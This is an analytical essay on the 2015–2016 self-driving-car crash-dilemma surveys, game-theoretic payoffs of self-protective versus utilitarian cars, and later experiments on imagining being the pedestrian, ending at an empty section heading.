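# The social dilemma of self-driving cars as evidence that people prefer machines that protect their owners

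## Crash dilemmas and why self-protective cars could be a social dilemma

The social dilemma of self-driving cars is a possible conflict between what each car buyer would choose and what would be best for everyone on the road. A buyer may want a car that protects its passengers no matter how many other people it harms. If every buyer gets one, more people die in traffic, including some buyers who are hit while crossing the street on foot.

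Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan named the social dilemma of self-driving cars. In 2015 they asked Americans how a self-driving car should behave when someone is bound to die. Respondents mostly said that the car should sacrifice its passenger if that saved enough pedestrians, and they welcomed such cars on the road, but they were less willing to buy one. *Science* published the paper in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints it with annotations. People often cite the paper for the broader claim that anyone given the choice will pick machines that serve their owner at other people's expense. Some now extend this claim to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, which is a large extrapolation from an online survey.

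### The crash dilemma

A crash dilemma is a hypothetical emergency in which a self-driving car must harm either its passengers or people outside it. Suppose a self-driving car is carrying one passenger when ten pedestrians appear in the road ahead, too close for it to stop in time. The car can either swerve into a barrier and kill only the passenger, or stay on course and kill only the pedestrians. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put almost exactly this case to participants in *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*, an earlier paper that reports three surveys.

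The case comes from the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2021) restates one of Thomson's versions, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will hit only one. Lawlor also points out that the "problem" is the puzzle of why people's intuitions about two similar-looking cases conflict, so no single crash scenario is a trolley problem by itself. Much of the writing on cars ignores this distinction.

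The philosopher Jason Millar set out the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car towards a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child trips and falls in the lane at the entrance. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar mainly wanted to know who should make that decision, and he compared it to the end-of-life decisions that doctors leave to their patients. But his version also put the machine's user at risk, unlike Thomson's bystander, and the question of what people would buy arises only because of that risk.

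Real crashes will not look like this, as the researchers acknowledge. The 2015 paper says such situations may be "exceedingly rare". Rahwan (2020), in *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make*, concedes that no accident offers two or three options that each kill somebody for certain. He replies that a car's software will still have to trade small risks between people, such as a slightly higher risk to the passenger for a lower one to pedestrians. The *Science* paper adds that millions of cars will sometimes meet even improbable events, and that the software needs some rule for them in any case. Rahwan's reply seems right, but it defends the example only as a simplified picture of a trade-off, not as a guide to how people would behave when the trade-off is small and uncertain.

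### Terms

A *utilitarian car* runs software that minimises the number of deaths, even if its own passengers die. A *self-protective car* runs software that protects its passengers, whatever the harm to others. The "self" is the owner or rider, not the machine. Economists use the word *principal* for a person on whose behalf someone or something else acts. The machine or AI agent that acts for the principal is the *delegate*. A self-protective car is a delegate that always puts its principal first. A utilitarian car serves its principal on every ordinary trip, but in a crash dilemma it may kill them to save strangers.

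A *stated preference* is what people say they would choose when nothing is at stake. A *revealed preference* is what they actually choose when they have to live with the consequences. The 2015 surveys measured only stated preferences, even when they asked about buying. The *approval-purchase gap* is the difference between how highly people rate utilitarian cars, either morally or as cars for others, and how willing they are to buy one themselves.

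Many questions about crash dilemmas are also *forced choices*, which offer only two outcomes and no option such as equal treatment or chance. This matters because staying on course and protecting the passenger are different policies that coincide in the example. Lawlor argues that cars should not swerve when swerving would put other people at risk, largely because pavements and crossings ought to remain places where people can count on being safe. A car with a fixed rule of braking and keeping to its lane would spare the lone passenger and hit the ten pedestrians, just as a self-protective car would. But the two cars would act differently if a lorry had stopped dead in the lane and one person were standing on the pavement beside it. The lane-keeping car would brake and hit the lorry, perhaps killing its own passenger, while the self-protective car would mount the pavement. Someone who picks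 "stay" in the ten-pedestrian case may want either of these cars, and their answer doesn't show which.

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each person gains by making a certain choice, but all are worse off if everyone makes it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Social Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chremos, Beaver and Malikopoulos, 2019) defines two terms that make this precise. A choice is *strictly dominant* if it leaves a player better off than any alternative, whatever the other players do. One outcome *Pareto dominates* another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, each player has a strictly dominant choice, but another available outcome Pareto dominates the one they reach when they all make that choice.

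### The payoffs

We can calculate whether self-protective cars fit that definition if we assume that each car carries one passenger and that the population is large and everybody in it both rides and walks. Let *q* be the chance that a person's car meets a crash dilemma in a given year, *k* the number of pedestrians at risk when it does, and *x* the share of cars that are utilitarian.

A person can die in their own car. That happens with probability *q* if the car is utilitarian, and never if it is self-protective. They can also die on foot, under somebody else's self-protective car. If there are *N* people with a car each, *N*(1 − *x*) of the cars are self-protective, and between them they kill on average *kqN*(1 − *x*) pedestrians a year. Spread over *N* people, that is *kq*(1 − *x*) each. So the yearly risk is

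- *q* + *kq*(1 − *x*) for the owner of a utilitarian car, and
- *kq*(1 − *x*) for the owner of a self-protective car.

The table shows a person's yearly risk of death from crash dilemmas, per 10 million, when *q* is 1 in 10 million and *k* is 10. The value of *q* is a round number for illustration, not an estimate from crash data.

| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
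|---|---|---|
| **Own car is utilitarian** | 1 | 11 |
| **Own car is self-protective** | about 0 | 10 |

In either column, the self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by 1, so it is the dominant choice. But if all owners choose it, they each face a risk of 10, compared with 1 if they all choose utilitarian cars. In a country with 100 million self-driving cars, about ten crash dilemmas a year would kill about ten people if all the cars were utilitarian and about a hundred if all were self-protective.

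Game theorists have standard names for these four numbers, and *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) applies them to drivers who do or don't make room for each other. The temptation is what a player gets by defecting while the others cooperate (here the risk of about 0). The sucker's payoff is what a player gets by cooperating while the others defect (11). The punishment is what each player gets when all defect (10), and the reward is what each gets when all cooperate (1).

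The owner's gain from a self-protective car is *q*, however many other people have one. Chremos and colleagues also find a constant gain in a problem unrelated to crashes, where travellers decide whether to go by automated car. Going by car brings a private benefit but adds to the harm from congestion and pollution, which all travellers share equally. Every traveller does better by taking the car, by the same margin whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if none of them took it.

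They also ask how many travellers must hold back before those who do are better off than if nobody did. The same calculation works for crash dilemmas. The owner of a utilitarian car is safer than people are in a world of self-protective cars when *q* + *kq*(1 − *x*) is less than *kq*, or when *x* is above 1/*k*. With ten pedestrians at risk, more than one car in ten must be utilitarian. If half the cars are utilitarian, their owners run a risk of 6 and the other owners a risk of 5, both well below the 10 that everyone would face if all cars were self-protective. Partial cooperation can therefore benefit even the people who are being taken advantage of, although each of them could still cut their own risk from 6 to 5 by switching to a self-protective car.

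In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović recounts a 2017 argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that if owners choose their own settings, even those who start with the self-sacrificing one will notice that selfish owners are exploiting them. In time they will switch too, until nobody is willing to die for the greater number and more people die overall. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should set one rule for all cars. The table supports their predicted outcome better than their account of how owners reach it. A purely self-interested owner would have chosen a self-protective car from the beginning, and a conscientious owner gains no more by switching late than by switching early, because the benefit is always 1 in 10 million. As others switch, only the apparent unfairness of the arrangement changes. The gradual shift that Gogoll and Müller describe therefore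 depends on how people react to being exploited, a psychological question that the payoffs don't settle.

The value of *q* doesn't affect whether there is a social dilemma, since it multiplies every cell of the table, but it greatly affects how much an owner gains from a self-protective car. With the numbers above, the owner avoids a one in 10 million chance of dying each year. A buyer might reasonably care more about the price or the boot space. Survey respondents are asked to imagine being in the crash, which removes the rarity that would make the risk easy to ignore in a showroom.

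### What the result needs

The all-utilitarian world is better for everyone only if *kq* is larger than *q*, which requires *k* to be above 1. In Millar's tunnel problem, *k* is only 1 because there is one child and one passenger. Everyone faces the same risk whether all cars swerve or all stay on course, so owners gain nothing by agreeing to swerve.

The assumption of one passenger per car is fairly safe. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) puts average occupancy well below 1.5. If each car carried *m* people, the same population would need fewer cars, so the pedestrian risk would fall to *kq*(1 − *x*)/*m* and the condition would become *k* > *m*. Even at 1.5 people per car, the all-self-protective risk with ten pedestrians would be about 6.7, compared with 1.

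The assumption of certain death is also easy to relax, and relaxing it brings the model closer to the small trade-offs that Rahwan has in mind. Suppose that swerving kills the passenger with probability *a*, and staying on course kills each pedestrian with probability *b*. The risk is then *aq* with utilitarian cars and *kbq* with self-protective ones, so utilitarian cars are safer if *kb* exceeds *a*. This can now be true even with a single pedestrian. If a belted passenger has a 10% chance of dying against the barrier and the pedestrian has an 80% chance of dying under the car, the yearly risks are 0.1 per 10 million with utilitarian cars and 0.8 per 10 million with self-protective ones. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a car should hit a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider, but they left the question for later work.

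The assumption that everybody both rides and walks is the one that could fail in practice. Suppose that the people who buy self-driving cars hardly ever walk near traffic, and that the people on foot cannot afford the cars. The buyers' risk is then 1 if they all have utilitarian cars and 0 if they all have self-protective ones, so they have no reason to agree among themselves to give up self-protection. If there are as many pedestrians as cars, switching from utilitarian to self-protective cars raises the pedestrians' risk from 0 to 10. The death toll is just as bad as when everybody both rode and walked. There may be an excellent moral case against such cars, but it is the same as the case against a factory that pollutes a river used by villages downstream. The buyers shift harm onto outsiders, so they do not face a social dilemma among themselves.

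In intermediate cases, buyers bear a fraction *w* of the pedestrian risk in the formula, and they are better off if all cars are utilitarian when *wk* is above 1. With ten pedestrians at risk (*k* = 10), buyers who bear a fifth of that risk face a risk of 2 if all cars are self-protective and 1 if all are utilitarian, so they are in a social dilemma. If they bear only a twentieth, the risks are 0.5 and 1, and there is no dilemma. Whether the term fits a given city therefore depends on what share of its pedestrians are buyers.

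The surveys cannot settle whether self-protective cars create a social dilemma. The *Science* paper calls the pattern of answers "the classic signature of a social dilemma", in which everyone is tempted to free-ride on others' restraint. But people who never walk anywhere could give the same answers. They could approve of cars that spare the larger number, be glad for other people to have them, and still want a self-protective car themselves, yet lose nothing if everyone else wanted one too. The ratings show a difference between what people approve of and what they say they would buy. The claim that everyone would be worse off with self-protective cars comes from the payoffs and the assumption about who is on foot.

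### From lower ratings to self-serving machines

The broader conclusion, that people will choose machines that serve their owner at others' expense, does not need the social dilemma. It would be just as true, and for the outsiders rather worse, if buyers and pedestrians were separate groups. It does need a series of other things to hold:

1. The 2015 respondents really did favour self-protective cars for themselves, by a margin large enough to matter.
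2. The answers express a lasting preference for protecting the owner. They would not change much if the question asked people to imagine being the pedestrian instead of the passenger.
3. The gap appears outside a sample of American internet users, and with other ways of asking.
4. People buy as they say they would, so that the stated preference predicts a revealed one, with price and rarity in the picture.
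5. Buyers get to choose. If manufacturers, fleet operators or the law decide how a car behaves in a crash, a buyer's preference may have little effect on what is on the road.
6. People also give selfish instructions to a delegate when the stakes are real and somebody else pays. Experiments with money can test this directly, without any cars.
7. What holds for a car in a rare and deadly emergency also holds for an AI agent, which acts for its principal in everyday dealings where the harm to others is usually smaller and often negotiable.

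## What the 2015 surveys asked and what people answered

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) reported six online surveys, conducted in 2015 with 1,928 participants in all. Only three asked how likely people were to buy a car with a particular kind of programming, which bears on whether they favoured self-protective cars for themselves. The other three asked what was moral or what the law should require.

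The researchers ran the surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The researchers dropped anyone who got it wrong, typically about 10% of the sample. They conceded that Mechanical Turk workers don't necessarily represent the US population.

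The published version of *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* mostly paraphrases its survey questions, but Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) gave the exact wording of three surveys in the appendix to an early draft. These seem to be the surveys that became Studies 1, 4 and 5. The designs match and the sample sizes are close. The draft covers 913 people, with nobody excluded, and the three published studies cover 825, just under 10% fewer. The participants were young, with a median age of 30 or 31 in each survey. Women were less enthusiastic about self-driving cars than men, by 0.7 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, so the researchers adjusted their later analyses for sex as well as age.

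The table lists what each survey measured. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the mean, and other figures are medians unless they are percentages. All scales run to 100.

| Study | People | How moral the sacrifice is | Others' cars | Own purchase | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% approve; rating 85 | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approve for one pedestrian, about 76% for many | not asked | not asked | not asked |
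| 3 | 259 | 54–66 with a family member aboard | not asked | 19 utilitarian, 50 self-protective | not asked |
| 4 | 267 | 50 points | 50 points | 33 points | not asked |
| 5 | 376 | 70 | not asked | not asked | 33–46 at most |
| 6 | 393 | asked, but no number in the text | not asked | 21 with regulation, 59 without | 36–48 at most |

### What people called moral

In Study 1, participants read the crash dilemma with one passenger and ten pedestrians. Most of them (76%, confidence interval 69 to 82%) thought it was more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They then used a slider to rate how self-driving cars should behave, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. A smaller share, 67%, expected manufacturers to build cars that minimise casualties, and the median rating for what cars would actually do was 70.

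The draft gives averages for what looks like the same 0-to-100 slider. The mean rating for how cars ought to behave was 74, well below the median of 85, so a minority must have given much lower ratings. Some participants imagined themselves in the car and others imagined a stranger of their own sex, but this made no detectable difference to their moral judgments.

People may have given answers they thought would sound good. Bonnefon doubts that they were trying to impress anyone with "noble" answers, according to Science News. The later surveys give his view some support, because participants who called the sacrifice moral also said they would rather not buy the car, which people trying to look noble would be unlikely to admit.

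Study 1's ratio of ten lives saved for one lost was generous, and approval depended heavily on it. In Study 2, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved. Approval rose with the number of lives, became strong once at least five were at stake, and reached about the same level as in Study 1. Crashes that threaten one or two pedestrians are surely more common than crashes that threaten ten, so in the cases cars would meet most often, there is probably less moral approval to set against people's reluctance to buy such a car.

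If people only counted deaths and broke ties at random, about half would choose to sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. Only 23% did, so most respondents must have had some further reason to let the car stay on course. Perhaps they gave extra weight to the passenger's life, or perhaps they disliked the idea of a car leaving its lane to kill somebody. Study 4 offers some evidence for the dislike of swerving. Its participants gave few points to a car that swerved into one bystander to spare one pedestrian, even though the passenger was safe either way. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* later summarised the moral finding as a belief that cars should value occupants and pedestrians equally. The answers to the one-for-one case fit that summary only if the dislike of swerving explains them.

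Participants in Study 3 imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral with a family member aboard than when they were alone, but the mean was still above the midpoint, somewhere between 54 and 66. PBS quotes Bonnefon as saying that even people who imagined a relative or their own child in the car "still said the car should kill them for the greater good". The average did fall on that side of the scale, but an average of about 60 shows only mild agreement, and a large minority could have thought the opposite.

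### The choice between two cars

Study 3 is the only survey in which people rated both a utilitarian car and an explicitly self-protective car as possible purchases. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that would minimise casualties, which in the story meant killing them and anyone riding with them. They did the same for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. The median was 19 for the utilitarian car and 50 for the self-protective one. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large (P < 0.001).

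The 19 comes from people who imagined a family member beside them, and Bonnefon and colleagues don't make clear whether the 50 does too. They report no purchase medians for people who imagined riding alone, but their chart shows averages for all three groups. In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, Benjamin Kahl reads the chart as showing a slight preference for the utilitarian car among people who imagined themselves alone. The notes on the same chart at Science in the Classroom are compatible with his reading. They describe both kinds of car as getting low purchase ratings, and the self-protective one as doing better when a family member was present.

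Kahl's reading is one person's view of a small difference on a chart, which is too little evidence to conclude that lone riders wanted to be sacrificed. But if the reading is even roughly right, the abstract of the *Science* paper is too broad, because it states that participants would prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs, without mentioning who else is in the car.

People often confuse the approval-purchase gap with a preference for the self-protective car over the utilitarian one. Suppose a woman who imagines riding alone gives 80 to the morality of the sacrifice, 35 to buying the utilitarian car and 33 to buying the self-protective one. Her answers show a wide approval-purchase gap but no preference for the self-protective car. She may not want a self-driving car, or may not want to spend the money. The chart caption in the *Science* paper reports an approval-purchase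 gap in general, and a larger one when people thought of their families. Concluding that people prefer machines that serve their owners requires evidence that they prefer the self-protective car. The printed numbers for that preference come from people thinking about their families.

Wanting to save a relative is also a different motive from wanting to save oneself. A father might accept a car that would kill him to spare ten strangers but refuse one that would kill his daughter as well. If he expected to drive her to school, he would buy the self-protective car for reasons that had little to do with selfishness. His choice would still endanger the ten strangers. But it would suggest that people want a machine to protect those they love, and leave open how they would instruct it when only their own interests were at stake.

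Medians also don't show how many individuals preferred which car. For example, five respondents could rate the utilitarian car 10, 15, 19, 80 and 90, and the self-protective car, in the same order, 5, 10, 50, 70 and 80. The medians would be 19 and 50, as in Study 3, but four of the five would prefer the utilitarian car. The significance test makes such a lopsided split unlikely in the real data, and most participants with a family member in mind probably did prefer the self-protective car. The press reported this as a fact about most people; Science News wrote that most of those who rated pedestrian-protecting cars as more moral wanted passenger-protecting cars for themselves. But the paper doesn't report what share of participants preferred each car.

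### Other people's cars and one's own

Study 4 was the only one in which the same people answered questions about both other people's cars and their own. It also provides more evidence about lone riders, because in the draft's wording each participant was the sole passenger. Participants read that engineers could program the car to always stay on course, always swerve, or choose between the two at random. They then divided 100 points among the three programs three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with such cars on the roads where they lived, and how willing they were to buy one. The questions came in random order.

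When swerving would kill the passenger and save ten pedestrians, participants gave the always-swerve program a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves. Other participants read that the car would instead swerve into a bystander on the side of the road. When this saved ten people, the always-swerve program scored well on all three questions, including the one about buying.

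This comparison is the best feature of the six surveys because it narrows down what participants objected to. They were willing to buy a car that would kill one person to save ten, as long as that person was outside the car. So when they gave a lower rating to the car that would kill its passenger, they must have been objecting to being the one who died, or at least to paying for the car that would kill them, rather than to swerving or to software that counts lives.

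Participants liked the utilitarian car less for themselves than for others, but their median of 33 points for always-swerve doesn't on its own show that they liked another car more. With three programs to choose from, an even split gives each about 33 points, so the typical buyer gave always-swerve an equal share. The paper's text doesn't give the breakdown of the other 67 points between the two remaining programs. If always-stay got 50 of them, buyers had a clear favourite, but if it got 33, they had none.

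Always-stay is also a poor stand-in for a self-protective car, as the lorry example showed. Participants in Study 4 could not choose a car that would do anything to save them. They could choose one that kept going, which happened to leave them unharmed in this story. The random program at least makes the question less of a forced choice than in the other surveys, because it lets people leave the outcome to chance.

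The *Science* paper reports a significant difference in Study 4 (P < 0.001), but this compares willingness to buy the car that kills its passenger with willingness to buy the car that kills a bystander. The approval-purchase gap depends on a different comparison, between other people's cars and one's own. For that comparison, the draft reports a much weaker result (P = 0.03), which combines the stories with one pedestrian and with ten. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least that large about once in 33 tries. The finding that people praise the utilitarian car for others but are reluctant to have it themselves also rests on a small number of people. The draft describes four versions of the story, and if the published survey split its 267 participants evenly between them, only about 67 read the one in which the passenger could die to save ten.

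The abstract says that participants "would like others to buy" such cars, but the draft asked how comfortable they were with the cars on local roads, which is a milder attitude. You can be comfortable with your neighbours driving electric cars without wanting them to buy one. Every participant also read the story from the passenger's seat, so the survey can't show how they would have rated the same cars after picturing themselves on the crossing.

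### Whether the law should require it

People rated the sacrifice as moral but, on average, did not want the law to require it. In Study 5, the researchers varied whether a human driver or a computer made the decision, and whether it saved one pedestrian or ten. The median moral rating was 70 for both human and computer. The researchers then asked how acceptable a law requiring the car or driver to swerve would be. Average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every version. It was highest for a computer that saved ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

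Participants were more willing to bind computers by law than human drivers. In the draft, this difference was clear among those who had pictured a stranger in the car and absent among those who had pictured themselves. I would treat this as only a hint that people, out of self-interest, are happier with a strict rule for machines when they aren't riding in one. Finding an effect in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ, and the draft reports no significant difference between them. The published text leaves this pattern out.

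Participants in Study 6 imagined riding alone, with an unspecified family member or with their own child, in a car that could sacrifice its passengers to reduce the number of deaths. They rated whether the government had a duty to require this, and how likely they were to consider buying a self-driving car with and without such a regulation. Support for regulation was highest among those who imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians, but the confidence interval for that group was still only 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it.

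That drop of 38 points is the largest difference in purchase ratings in the six surveys, but it doesn't by itself show that people prefer self-protective cars, because participants weren't comparing a utilitarian car with a self-protective one. According to MIT's press release, *Driverless cars* (2016), the unregulated car could presumably have any programming. Someone might have rated it higher because they expected it to protect them, wanted to choose for themselves, or disliked government rules about cars. The answers in Study 5 suggest that dislike of compulsion played some part, since participants rated a human driver's self-sacrifice highly and still didn't want a law requiring it.

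Bonnefon and colleagues compared this resistance to parents' objections to compulsory vaccination, where a parent avoids a perceived risk to their own child and raises the risk to others. They also warned that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented by putting people off self-driving cars. Whether that would happen depends on many things besides these ratings.

### Less willing and unwilling

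The researchers described their results to journalists in stronger terms than the ratings support. In the MIT release, Rahwan said that everybody wanted their own car to protect them "at all costs". Shariff told Motherboard that people recognised the moral thing to do but "just don't want to be paying money" for a car that could decide to sacrifice them. These remarks describe people who refuse the utilitarian car and insist on the self-protective one. But the typical respondent in Study 3 gave the self-protective car 50 out of 100, which is roughly neutral. The utilitarian car's median rating of 19 was low, but it isn't a refusal on a scale that starts at 1, and half the respondents gave the car 19 or more.

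Some of the reporting also mixed up the questions. According to the MIT release, the morality rating of the car that kills its passenger fell by a third when respondents considered riding in it. The paper reports no such fall. The figures that fit are the 50 and 33 points in Study 4, but the 33 points are for buying the car. The release also says that people were only a third as likely to buy a regulated car, which seems to come from dividing 21 by 59. But slider ratings aren't probabilities, and nobody knows whether a person who answers 59 is nearly three times as likely to buy a car as one who answers 21.

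In the paper, Bonnefon and colleagues predict that if both kinds of car were on sale, "few people would be willing to ride in utilitarian AVs" (autonomous vehicles). I think this goes too far, because they asked about buying, and a person who wouldn't buy a utilitarian car might still ride in one as a taxi. They also write that people tend to agree that everyone would be better off with utilitarian cars. But the questions they describe were about what was moral and which cars people would be comfortable with, and a person can think a policy is right without believing it benefits everyone.

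Shariff explains the low purchase ratings by saying that people won't pay for a car that may sacrifice them. This is plausible, and the bystander version of Study 4 supports it, but the paper describes no survey question about people's reasons. In the stories, the software always reads the situation correctly and the outcome is certain. A respondent might reasonably have doubted this and worried that a car programmed to crash itself in some situations would one day do so after mistaking a plastic bag for a pedestrian. That person would avoid the utilitarian car because they distrusted the software, and might change their mind once it had a good record.

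The researchers acknowledged some of these limits, noting that their stories contained no uncertainty and that a fuller treatment would have to deal with expected risk and blame. They asked, for instance, whether a buyer who knowingly picked one version of a car's moral software would be to blame for the harm it did. The answer could strongly affect whether people buy a self-protective car, because the car is less attractive if its owner may be held responsible for the ten people it runs over. Respondents in 2015 had no reason to consider that.

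They also wrote that the gap between 59 and 21 in Study 6 was statistically huge but reflected public feeling "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and was "not guaranteed to persist". Hardly any of the respondents can have ridden in a self-driving car at that time, or checked the price of one.

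## How answers change when people imagine being the pedestrian

Participants in the 2015 surveys pictured themselves, a relative or a stranger as the car's passenger, but never themselves as pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on the *Science* paper, argued that this could explain why people approved of utilitarian cars but didn't want to buy one. Car buyers are also pedestrians, but a respondent who reads only the passenger's side may not think about the danger from other people's self-protective cars.

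They expected people to become more willing to buy the utilitarian car if the story included both roles. Kusev and others had already found a similar effect in trolley cases, where people chose to save the larger number more often after reading the full consequences of both options. Their commentary also proposed using the same wording to ask how willing people were to buy each car and how willing they were for others to buy it. That would have been a cleaner comparison than the 2015 one, which compared willingness to buy the cars with comfort at having them on local roads. The group's later experiments tested the idea about roles but didn't ask about other people's purchases.

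### The £50,000 experiments

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reported three online experiments with 300 people each. Participants averaged about 50 years old, some 20 years older than the people in the 2015 surveys. In Experiment 1a, participants read about a self-driving car with one passenger and ten pedestrians in its path. Half read the usual version, in which the main character is the passenger. The others read that the main character could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Within each half, the main character was either the participant or a stranger called Sam.

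Participants then rated how moral it would be to program a car to swerve and how moral to program it to stay. They also divided £50,000 between the two cars and had to spend all of it. As in Study 4 of the 2015 surveys, the self-protective option was really a car that stays on its path.

Experiment 1b repeated the procedure with new people and an unnamed stranger, in case the name Sam had influenced anyone. The table shows the average amount participants gave the utilitarian car minus the amount they gave the self-protective one.

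| Story | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b |
|---|---|---|
| You are the passenger | −£10,040 | −£5,973 |
| A stranger is the passenger | +£10,640 | +£11,307 |
| You could be the passenger or a pedestrian | +£30,027 | +£28,360 |
| A stranger could be the passenger or a pedestrian | +£32,813 | +£30,813 |

In Experiment 1a, people who imagined being only the passenger gave about £20,000 to the utilitarian car and £30,000 to the self-protective one. People who imagined that they could be either the passenger or the pedestrian gave about £40,000 and £10,000, respectively. Chance can't plausibly explain a change of that size, and the change was almost as large when the experiment was repeated.

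The passenger-only groups also help answer a question the 2015 surveys left open: whether people riding alone prefer the self-protective car. In Experiment 1a they did, by a 60–40 split of the money. The evidence from Experiment 1b is weaker. The group had only about 75 people and their answers varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −£13,300 to +£1,300, and an even split is possible. Still, the critics of the original surveys produced better evidence than the surveys did that lone riders lean slightly towards protecting themselves.

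The results for strangers suggest that the respondent's own survival is only part of the explanation. In Experiment 1a, the balance moved about £21,000 towards the utilitarian car when Sam replaced the participant as the passenger. It moved another £22,000 when Sam could be either the passenger or a pedestrian. Putting the main character among the ten pedestrians makes them harder to overlook, which may affect even readers who aren't in the story.

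### Whether the gap closed

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a forced split of £50,000 can't show whether anybody wants either car. In Experiment 2 they therefore asked people to rate each car separately, on ten-point scales, for how willing they were to buy it and to ride in it. Some participants imagined being alone, and others imagined being with a family member, in which case there were 20 pedestrians instead of ten. The table again shows the utilitarian car's score minus the self-protective car's.

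| Question | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| How moral, alone | +1.11 | +4.35 |
| How moral, with a family member | −1.20 | +3.83 |
| Willing to buy | −1.09 | +2.86 |
| Willing to ride | −1.27 | +2.90 |

Including a family member in the story made no detectable difference to buying or riding, so lone passengers leaned towards the self-protective car here too. But in the passenger-only version, people with a family member in the story thought the self-protective car was more moral, whereas the 2015 respondents had mildly favoured the sacrifice in that situation.

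When people imagined being both the passenger and the pedestrian, they favoured the utilitarian car on every question. Martin and colleagues conclude that imagining both roles removes the inconsistency between what people call moral and what they would buy. But the gap between the two did not shrink in Experiment 2, which measured moral approval and willingness to buy on the same scale. Averaged across the alone and family versions, the utilitarian car's moral score was about 1 point higher than its purchase score when people imagined only the passenger, and about 1.2 points higher when they imagined both roles. Both scores rose by about four points, which brought the purchase score above zero.

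They also argue that moral judgements shaped the purchases, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. For participants who read about themselves in Experiment 1a, about half of the effect on spending passed through their moral ratings, and in Experiment 1b about a third did. But participants answered the questions in random order, and the method assumes the direction of influence, so they could just as well have decided which car they liked and then called it the moral one.

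### Self-interest in three different problems

We can test whether imagining both roles removes the social dilemma by asking which car a person would want if a crash dilemma occurred and they cared only about surviving it. Let *p* be the chance that they are the passenger, and 1 − *p* the chance that they are one of the pedestrians. A utilitarian car kills them with probability *p* and a self-protective car with probability 1 − *p*. They should want the utilitarian car if *p* is below one half, and the self-protective car if it is above.

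| Problem | Chance of being the passenger | Risk of death if the car is utilitarian | Risk of death if it is self-protective | Self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | the self-protective car |
| Even odds of either role | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | neither |
| Veil of ignorance | 1/10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | the utilitarian car |

For a real buyer, *p* is practically 1. She will also walk near traffic, but her purchase doesn't change how other people's cars treat her. Her own car could hit her while driving itself to the kerb to collect her, but such cases can hardly matter much. So being a pedestrian as well gives her no selfish reason to buy a utilitarian car.

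Martin and colleagues say their both-roles story gives participants even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian. Self-interest then gives participants no reason to prefer either program, because each would kill them half the time. If participants understood the story that way, their strong preference for the utilitarian car must come from something else, most likely concern for the larger number of lives.

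But the story as they quote it doesn't mention any odds. It says that you could be the sole passenger or "one of the 10 pedestrians". A participant might reasonably count eleven people and conclude that she has a 1 in 11 chance of being the passenger. The utilitarian car would then kill her 1 time in 11 and the self-protective car 10 times in 11, so she could choose the utilitarian car out of self-interest. We can't tell from the answers how many people read it this way. The same doubt applies to the stranger version, since a participant who wanted to save Sam would also do best to swerve if Sam was probably on the road. But this reading can't fully explain the results, because participants gave more money to the utilitarian car even when Sam was certain to be its victim.

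The philosopher John Rawls popularized the veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing rules for society without knowing what place you will have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, turned this into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. In the version about cars, they told participants that they would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve, and a 9 in 10 chance if it required the car to stay on course. They also asked participants to answer purely out of self-interest.

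Martin and colleagues object that swerving is the safer bet under these odds, so the answers don't show whether people were acting out of concern for others or self-preservation. This is a fair criticism of the exercise alone, but Huang and colleagues were mainly interested in what people decided afterwards. Participants who had first reasoned behind the veil later made more utilitarian choices, including in a policy decision about self-driving cars and in a real donation to charity. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to impartial thinking and say that neither reasoning about probabilities nor perspective-taking in general can explain it. In the review article *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) argue again for even odds and call their own method a new type of veil of ignorance.

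### A rule for every car or a car of one's own

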